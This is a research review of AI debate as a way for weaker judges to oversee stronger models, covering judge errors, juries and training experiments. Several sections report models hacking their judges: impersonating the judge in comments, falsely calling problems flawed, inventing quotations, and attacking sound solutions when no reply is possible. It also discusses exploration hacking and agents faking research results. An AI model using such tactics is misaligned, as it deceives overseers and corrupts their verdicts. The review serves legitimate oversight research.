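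Suppose another judge is right 95% of the time but always believes a debater who cites a certain kind of statistic. Few debates include such statistics at the start of training, so the judge appears very accurate. But a debater who happens to use one wins, and training makes it more likely to use one again. Eventually every debate may contain one, and the supervisor could not then predict the judge's rulings from its earlier accuracy. Running more debates makes this worse because it gives the debaters more chances to find the weakness. The judge who is right 58% of the time could therefore be safer to use for training.

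The manipulation in the detective debates is of this second kind. It helps whichever side uses it, so a payoff based on winning rewards it on both sides. If a win is worth one point, the average reward is 0.086 points per debate. If both sides use it equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the judge would be reading two manipulative arguments. A shared score based on the judge's accuracy would penalise manipulation by the false side, but only where there is an answer key.

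If most judges start with the same misconception, a debater can build its case on it. Mistakes about scattered, unrelated facts are harder to exploit because they are close to random from the debaters' point of view.

### Juries and votes

A jury is an obvious remedy for unreliable judges. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict will be right 65% of the time. With seven judges, the figure rises to 71%.

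Juries are much less effective at correcting errors that judges share. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on six questions out of ten, and only 15% of the time on the other four, where most of them hold the same false belief. Their average accuracy is again 60%. A majority of three is right 97% of the time on the first group of questions and 6% on the second, for an average of 61%. Accuracy stays close to 60% however large the jury becomes, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to repeat the shared mistake.

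Voudouris and others argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries might reduce the risk. They say the jurors should be diverse, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Carro and colleagues tested this argument by grouping their human participants after the fact and working out how each group would have voted.

| Decision | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
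|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains are nearly 20 points and statistically significant, and confidence-weighted voting produced the highest final accuracy of any method in the study. But much of the apparent gain comes from the low starting point. Before the debate, the individuals in these groups were right about 47% of the time, and when people are more often wrong than right, their vote tends to be less accurate than they are individually. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, which raised individual accuracy to 61.3%. A simple vote added only about one point to that, and a weighted vote four. The percentages fit a total of 72 groups, so weighting the votes produced just two more correct verdicts than counting them equally.

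Discussion didn't help the judges either. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

Discussion can make a jury of model judges less accurate when its members have to agree. In one experiment, each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two assigned one general belief and the third assigned the other. Copies whose answer was in the minority after the debate were about three times as likely to change it during discussion as copies in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). When the panel had to agree, more than half of the minority judges switched to the majority's answer, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

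Under pressure to conform, judges in the minority gave up a correct belief 25.8% of the time, but switched from the false belief to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues think this may challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though the judges were discussing beliefs the researchers had assigned to them.

Panels of different models did better. Minority judges on these panels were more likely to abandon a false answer than a correct one, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical models, discussion lowered accuracy slightly. This supports using diverse panels, but the judges on mixed panels also had different made-up personalities, so it isn't clear which difference helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any method.

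### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A different approach tries to make the debate tolerate the judge's systematic errors. One proposal assumes that people answer all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly, though nobody knows which ones they get wrong. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions. If the debate reaches a question in the set, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

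If Alice's conclusion rests on a single question, Bob can include that question in his set and win. If she has ten separate pieces of evidence and needs only six to hold, Bob must overrule the judge on at least five to win. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of the permitted size. An answer that depends on one of the judge's blind spots would no longer be enough, because Bob could overrule the judge there.

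Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of Bob, in a variation on cross-examination. To check whether a question is in the set, someone asks the frozen copy, then resets it so that earlier questions cannot influence its answers. To make sure that Bob isn't rejecting too much, they also ask the copy about a random sample of questions and count how often it objects.

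It is hard to say which questions the sample should come from. People may be reliable on questions from ordinary life, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that almost never come up there. Together, these might make up less than ε of ordinary questions, and the judge could be wrong about all of them. Sampling from the questions that arise in debates would avoid this mismatch, but then the assumption that people rarely make mistakes has to hold for the strange questions too.

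A commenter raised the opposite problem, that Alice could lose even with a sound argument. Any one topic covers only a tiny part of what people might be asked, so if Bob can choose which questions to reject after learning the topic, he could reject every relevant one without using up his allowance.

The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. One reply was to give some of the questions to teams with more time and expertise and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judge. The other was to raise ε until the debates stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. This second method would set Bob's allowance by how much caution is possible while the debates remain useful, which may be less than the judge's actual errors require.

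## Language models as weaker judges

In many debate experiments, the judge is a language model less capable than the debaters. Researchers use this gap in ability to represent the gap between people and an AI that reasons better than they do.

### What a model judge can stand in for

Researchers use language models as judges mainly because human judging takes so much time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, collected 896 judgments about COVID-19 for their experiment with mainstream and sceptical judges, at roughly 11 minutes each, or more than 160 hours in total. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for their 2024 study. A model judge also lets researchers change one thing at a time, for example by having a different judge read exactly the same debates.

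Human trials can also fail before they produce any results. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a plan for non-programmers to judge debates about what a piece of code outputs. The researchers dropped the plan after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. The debaters would have been just as weak with a model as the judge, but finding that out would have cost much less.

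Results with model judges matter directly when developers use models to supply training rewards, but they are weaker evidence about human judges. Rahman and colleagues found that, after debates on COVID-19 claims, ordinary model judges were right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%. Models told to take on the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time, so changing the instructions raised accuracy by almost nine points. Two judges with the same average may also be wrong about different claims.

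*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares how language models and people rate debate speeches. Some models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. In Carro and colleagues' science debates, people became more accurate, while most weaker models did not.

Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that training had prepared their model judges much better for answering questions directly than for judging debates. If so, a model may judge debates badly for a reason that doesn't apply to people. They also named a key uncertainty that no experiment with model judges can settle, which is whether human judges can follow a superhuman system's arguments.

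### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues (2024) went beyond hidden stories and used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, only the debaters could read the source text. In five, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, everyone saw the same material. The last had questions about images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models served as judges.

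When sides were assigned at random, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task, though consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. Debate compared less favourably with a judge working alone.

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, hidden text | Debate against judge alone, same text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
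| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The difference was not significant on the image questions either. The two middle rows show a small benefit or none. Kenton and colleagues regard these rows as the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters.

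Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve came from a test of common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

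When the strong model could choose its side, it chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with no hidden source and 71% of the image questions. As with the hidden texts, judges rejected more of its wrong choices in open debate than in open consultancy, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

Other changes made little difference. Three rounds were no better than one, and selecting the most persuasive of four drafts did not help. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect or tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues guessed that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Experiments with newer models suggest almost the opposite, that judges benefit from a debate when they check its claims.

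### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This baseline is harder to beat than consultancy in which the model argues for a randomly assigned side.

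The judge could see everything the debaters saw. The coding task had 976 problems from programming competitions, and a solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The logic task had 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and uses it to produce a new grid, which must be exactly right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy because most of the proposed solutions were correct. Let a be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, d the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and e its total number of mistakes. The F1 score is 2a / (2a + e) for correct solutions and 2d / (2d + e) for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

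Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 80% accurate, but its F1 scores are 89% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 44%. Another judge accepts 70 of the right solutions and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. It is also 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 69%.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
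|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats this lower figure as the more reliable estimate.

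On the logic puzzles, the judge made the fewest mistakes when it heard from both the proposer and a critic. When the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw only the solution, it accepted a wrong answer on 13.3% of the puzzles and rejected a right one on 10.8%. Hearing the proposer's defence cut wrong rejections to 0.8% but raised wrong acceptances to 18.3%. Adding a critic, which gave the judge reasons to doubt bad solutions, reduced wrong acceptances to 8.3% and wrong rejections to zero.

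### The gap between critic and judge

Debate helped in only three of the five pairs. Neither the debater's advantage in solving problems nor the models' greater skill at checking solutions than producing them explains this, because both held in all five pairs. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims.

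The next table shows both conditions. The judge's error rate is the share of solutions it misjudged when it saw only the solution. The critic's error rate is the share of solutions on which it took the wrong position. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Judge | Judge's errors, solution only | Critic's errors | Own checking, consultancy to debate |
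|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 88% to 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 67% to 53% |

In one coding problem, the program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree size counts the node itself and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, from a root of size 3 and two leaves of size 1. The proposer's program wrongly treated a total of 3 as possible. Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through the three-node case and rejected the program.

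In one failed case, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misreported what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The proposed conditions remain a hypothesis because the experiment covered only five pairs. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The logic puzzles were also harder than the coding problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's lead from more general differences in ability. For the two pairs without a gain, the data rule out only improvements larger than about three to five points. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts used for the figures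 on checking, and no person tested how reliable its labels were. In a later version of their post, Elasky and colleagues report gains on mathematics for the same three pairs and describe a minimum level of capability for the judge.

They recommend measuring the critic's lead on a small set of questions with known answers before using debate. This is sensible where such questions exist, but the lead may not carry over to questions without known answers.

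Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A supervisor who adopted the critic's position would have had nearly the same labels without a judge. The judge is there in case the critic is dishonest, which this experiment barely tested. The instructions for the coding task described the exchange as a collaborative review that both participants could win, and told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a weak model can use honest criticism than of whether competition makes criticism honest.

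### Rebuttals, second opinions and stronger judges

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and made no measurable difference to macro-F1. Once the proposer had written its solution, a full debate on a logic puzzle cost about $0.49 with the Gemini models, compared with $0.13 for one critique and a verdict. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them better, but this experiment included no training.

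*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a trial on the coding problems in which two consultants independently wrote and defended their own solutions. Compared with using a single consultant, macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen judge and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The extra computation used by a second advocate therefore doesn't explain the critic's effect.

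The researchers also gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge as large as the debaters. Its macro-F1 after consultancy was 80.5%, compared with 69.2% for the original judge. The score after debate stayed at about 84%, so debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the larger judge also received the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. A better judge benefits less from the critic, as the proposed condition implies. These results also show how much a reported gain depends on the judge and its instructions, even when the debates are identical.

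### When both answers are wrong

In experiments that assign sides, one debater is always right, but AI systems that propose their own answers may all be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment in which two debaters each wrote a solution and argued about both. The judge could accept both solutions, only one, or neither. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks and logic puzzles.

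On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, when both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing from two consultants who did not respond to each other. Across all the programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw no speeches. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge would have given without speeches, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse.

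Elasky and Nakasako think that when a judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. The judge could reject both but seldom did. But their early data suggest that it leaned toward calling both solutions correct, which would make it unlikely to reject both even if it didn't believe that exactly one side was right.

Faulty tests may explain part of this result. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench, and the researchers had already repaired some of them. When they later reviewed all 1,140 original tasks, they flagged problems in 646. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test required nine. If two debaters both wrote sensible programs, the test would mark both wrong, and a judge persuaded by their reasoning would count as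 having failed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the 90% figure to such faults and not to a weakness of debate. However, consultancy was scored with the same faulty tests, so the faults explain the gap only if debate was better at convincing the judge that these programs were sound. The 11% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often judges miss a shared error, and rerunning the experiment on the repaired tasks would test it.

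The February results were mostly unfavourable to debate even apart from these cases. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one, and showing the judge the solutions without any speeches usually worked at least as well as either. Debate did better only on the logic puzzles with a single proposer, when debaters submitted the best of four drafts of each speech. Selecting drafts this way raised accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a similar selection in 2024. The gains reported in May came from other models and different programming tasks, so they don't refute the February results.

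### Rules that must name a winner

If both answers are wrong, a judge who has to name a winner will reward a wrong answer, however carefully the judge reads. Suppose each debater is right 60% of the time. Both will be wrong in 16% of debates if their mistakes are independent, and in 40% if they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes. Training on those debates reinforces the winner's wrong answer. This does less harm when answers can be partly right, because the better of two wrong answers may still be an improvement, but a program that fails its tests is useless even if the other program was worse.

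One remedy is to let the judge decline to choose. The framework in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* allows a debate to end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The February experiment suggests that offering this option isn't enough, because its judge could reject both solutions but rarely did. Judges may need training on debates in which both sides are wrong.

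Allowing both debaters to win also makes collusion possible again, since two debaters could gain by praising each other's wrong answers.

Debating a single proposed answer avoids this. The answer is either correct or incorrect, so either the proposer who defends it or the opponent who attacks it must be right. In a set of judge instructions that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, Alice wins if her original answer is correct and Bob wins if it is not. The judge can name a winner in every debate without having to endorse a wrong answer. The disadvantage is that Bob also benefits when the judge rejects a right answer. In the May 2026 experiment, critics who were free to agree still objected to a right solution on 3% to 11% of the coding problems, and a critic rewarded only for rejections would have a reason to do so more often.

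## Training debaters to win and the effect on verdicts

In most of these experiments, the models argued as instructed but were not trained on the verdicts. Debate is meant to be a training method, in which each verdict changes how the model argues next time. Such training could make judges more accurate if debaters learn to find evidence and expose errors, or less accurate if they learn to exploit the judges.

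### How a verdict changes the model

In self-play, one model argues both sides. A round of training works like this:

1. Two copies of the model debate a question.
2. The judge reads the debate and gives a verdict or a credence.
3. A formula turns the judge's output into a reward for each copy.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that speeches like the ones that scored well become more likely.

This training loop doesn't require the true answer, and researchers use an answer key only to check its effect. They can check whether verdicts become more accurate and, when the model proposes its own answer instead of being assigned a side, whether its answers improve. The second check matters more once people use the model without a debate.

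*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt with models based on Claude 2. Each debater wrote one speech about a hidden story, and its reward was the judge's log-odds for its side. The debaters became more persuasive, but judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% only when the researchers also trained the judge on the true answers. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing debates stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably become better at reading debates.

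### The first gain from training the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to make a judge more accurate by training only the debaters. Their debaters also argued assigned sides about stories the judge could not read. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was overconfident at first. It accepted a consultant's answer 72% of the time, although only half of the answers were right. They corrected this by training it on human verdicts from two earlier studies, then kept it unchanged while they trained the debater. For the debater, they used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and first trained it to imitate debates from the same studies.

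In each training debate, one copy wrote two versions of its speech at each of its two turns. This gave four possible endings, and the judge scored each one. A speech's reward was the judge's average credence in that copy's side across the endings that included the speech.

The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Ordinary DPO uses only which response was better, while the variant also uses the size of the difference. If two speeches have rewards C₀ and C₁, the model learns to prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₀ − C₁))). Rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%. Rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 give 52%, so the model learns very little from a near tie.

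Training made the debaters better at winning. The first version won 31% of its debates against the other versions, and the final one won 67%. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the first (p < 10⁻⁶). Training made consultants more persuasive too, raising the share of their answers that the judge accepted from 36% to about half, but the judge's accuracy did not rise.

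| What the judge read | Average accuracy across training | Effect of a more skilled debater or consultant |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | No clear trend |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% | No clear trend |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% | No clear trend |
| Debate | 77% | More accurate |

The setup in the second row corrects for a judge who is generally too trusting or too suspicious, because the same bias affects both answers. The setup in the third row also lets the judge compare the two cases directly. Together, these changes account for seven points of the nine-point difference between a single consultant and debate.

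The rest may come from what the models learned in training. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the first version did. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, which ranked the debater versions almost exactly as the trained judge did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they learned was specific to the trained judge.

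A one-turn version of the experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of the format. With one turn each, debaters cannot answer each other, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript as a judge who sees two consultants side by side. Judges were equally accurate with the two methods at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. Competing for the verdict during training therefore seems to teach models to argue in ways that help the judge more, even when neither side can refute the other.

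The gain is small, and it comes from one small model arguing about stories that the judge could not read. Half of the training rewarded the model for defending false answers. The experiment shows that training a model to win debates can help a judge, but it can't show whether the model's own answers become more truthful.

### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

In the 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues gave a model, Alice, competition mathematics problems to solve. A second copy of the model, Bob, criticised Alice's solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge's votes determined how Alice and Bob split the reward. Both copies could reason privately before writing.

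The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

The researchers compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge reads Alice's solution with no criticism. They also trained Alice directly on the true answers to estimate the best result any judge could produce.

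They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. If she learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Alice's reward rises from 0.80 to 0.94 per problem, but the MCC falls to 0.34 and she still solves only 75 problems. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking, which here means judge hacking.

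| Training method | Peak accuracy of Alice's answers on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the judge | 72.6% | Falls |
| Alice and Bob, with the judge | 74.7% | Stays near its peak |
| Alice alone, with the true answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers, and accuracy did not fall as training continued. The second result is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably keep training as long as the reward was rising.

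When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did 60% of the way through. She also relied on authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

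Two details make the comparison less certain. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay hacking, so the stable accuracy may not be entirely due to Bob.

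Adding a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, gave no advantage in early runs with this judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy then both rose with each added turn, from one to three. With three turns, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with two turns and the stronger judge.

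Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than judging one at a time. Comparing solutions is evidently not enough when the judge sees no argument against either. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy fell quickly afterward.

Hacking also spread easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, training on true answers generalised much worse, but Alice's ability to win over the judge still generalised fairly well. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Even a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of harm.

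### Why Bob may mislead the judge

Training did not make Bob honest, even though his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he received more reward when Alice lost. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

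In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain that this can be acceptable because they would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side. If Alice has to satisfy the judge despite Bob's strongest attack on her solution, her best strategy should be to answer correctly.

This works only if Bob's attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones. The invented figures below show why. Alice gets 80% of her answers right and earns one point each time the judge accepts her answer.

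| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average gain from being right | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Bob | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 80% |
| Bob misleads, but does better against wrong answers | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 58% |
| Bob wins almost every debate | 5% | 5% | 0 | 23% |

In the second row, Bob makes the judge much less accurate but gives Alice a stronger reason to be right. Her gain from a correct answer is the agent score difference, which can rise while judge accuracy falls. In the third row, she gains nothing from a correct answer. Something like this probably happened in the early runs without a word limit, in which Alice's accuracy collapsed.

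Allowing Bob to mislead causes other problems. Anyone reading the debate after training could not rely on his criticisms. Alice and Bob are also the same model with different instructions, so the model that people would use has bluffed during training. Kenton and colleagues leave the broader effects of debate training on deception to future work.

They also tried a knowledge-based reward for Bob. In one test, he judged Alice's solutions himself and was rewarded for being right, and he learned to do this well. In another, he was rewarded only for convincing the frozen judge of the true verdict, whether that meant defending Alice or refuting her. This removed his incentive to mislead the judge, but his reward rose very slowly. Since Bob could learn which solutions were correct, the obstacle was probably the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

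### Better answers from a less accurate judge

In another 2026 experiment, similar to the one in the second row of the table, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a much weaker Llama model as judge. One copy of the Qwen model proposed a solution and another criticised it, in debates of two or four turns. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than when it trained with the judge alone.

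The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still improved, presumably because a correct solution still had some advantage.

This is weak evidence that debate improves answers, since the main comparison used one training run per method and the researchers put more work into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the researchers limited how long it could reason. The evidence that critics learn to exploit judges is stronger, because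 it agrees with what Bob did in the DeepMind study. Carro and colleagues describe preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

If a fixed critic is enough to keep Alice honest, developers could avoid training a critic that misleads. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting the speeches that the judge scored best, without updating any model. For each of 28 problems in programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers could then select more strongly for winning solutions, winning criticisms or both.

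On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made it accept more of them but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic largely restored the accuracy. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their early runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than training Alice alone. The two findings may be compatible, because selection is a milder pressure than training. A fixed critic may cope with the solutions a model already tends to write but not with the new tricks the model learns in training. Arcadia Alignment also warn that their method was too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

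### From winning debates to a safe system

Even if training works as intended, developers need a reason to trust the finished model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a safety case could provide one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results.

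The argument has four steps. Training teaches the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. Further training during use keeps that fraction small. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues have prover-estimator debate in mind but intend the argument to work for other protocols too. It depends on the following assumptions.

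| Assumption | What has to be true | Tested in these training experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Training reaches strategies that neither debater could improve much | Partly |
| Exploration | The model doesn't avoid trying strategies that would earn more reward | Partly |
| No obfuscated arguments | A false argument can't win just because its flaw is too hard to find | No |
| Stability | Small errors about individual claims don't overturn the conclusion | No |
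| Good human input | The judge, a model that imitates people, makes few systematic errors | Partly, with model judges |
| Continued training | Training during use keeps the error rate from rising | No |
| Low stakes | A small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm | No |

To test whether training converged, Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice from different points in training debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, with no clear sign that they were cycling between strategies. This suggests that training converged, though not necessarily on the best strategies available. Results may also differ between protocols, since Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, could not get small models to learn prover-estimator debate at all.

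Exploration can fail if a model deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reinforce, which is called exploration hacking. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy reached about the same peak as before.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues found a case where training worked less well. They first taught a critic to accept a liar's false claims about health while staying critical on other subjects. It then caught only 8% of the health lies. Training with a judge that always penalised the critic for accepting a lie raised the figure to 74%, and it was still rising when training ended. Recovery was slower with judges that sometimes rewarded the critic for accepting a lie.

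In their second experiment, two debaters trained by self-play while instructed to answer health questions wrongly. The debaters' accuracy recovered on other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed it further. The judge usually penalised the behaviour, so the debaters were not hiding it well. The main problem was that what they learned on other subjects no longer carried over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When the researchers raised this share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on both. In the DeepMind study, Alice was instructed to be wrong on every problem, so training could correct the behaviour everywhere, but a model that misbehaves only on rare questions would be harder to correct.

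Obfuscated arguments and stability remain untested because most of these experiments used short debates in which the judge read everything. Guan and Hou did have one model divide each claim into smaller ones and follow only one of them, but the models failed to learn and the researchers did not measure obfuscation. The safety case also assumes that a chain of explicit arguments can establish the truth. Buhl and colleagues doubt that this always holds in AI research, where experts may rely on intuitions they can't fully justify about which ideas are promising.

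The experiments are most relevant to the quality of the judge. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic errors, and trained critics found such errors in the model judges in both mathematics experiments. Word limits contained the problem in the DeepMind study, but none of these studies trained debaters against human judges, whose weaknesses may be different.

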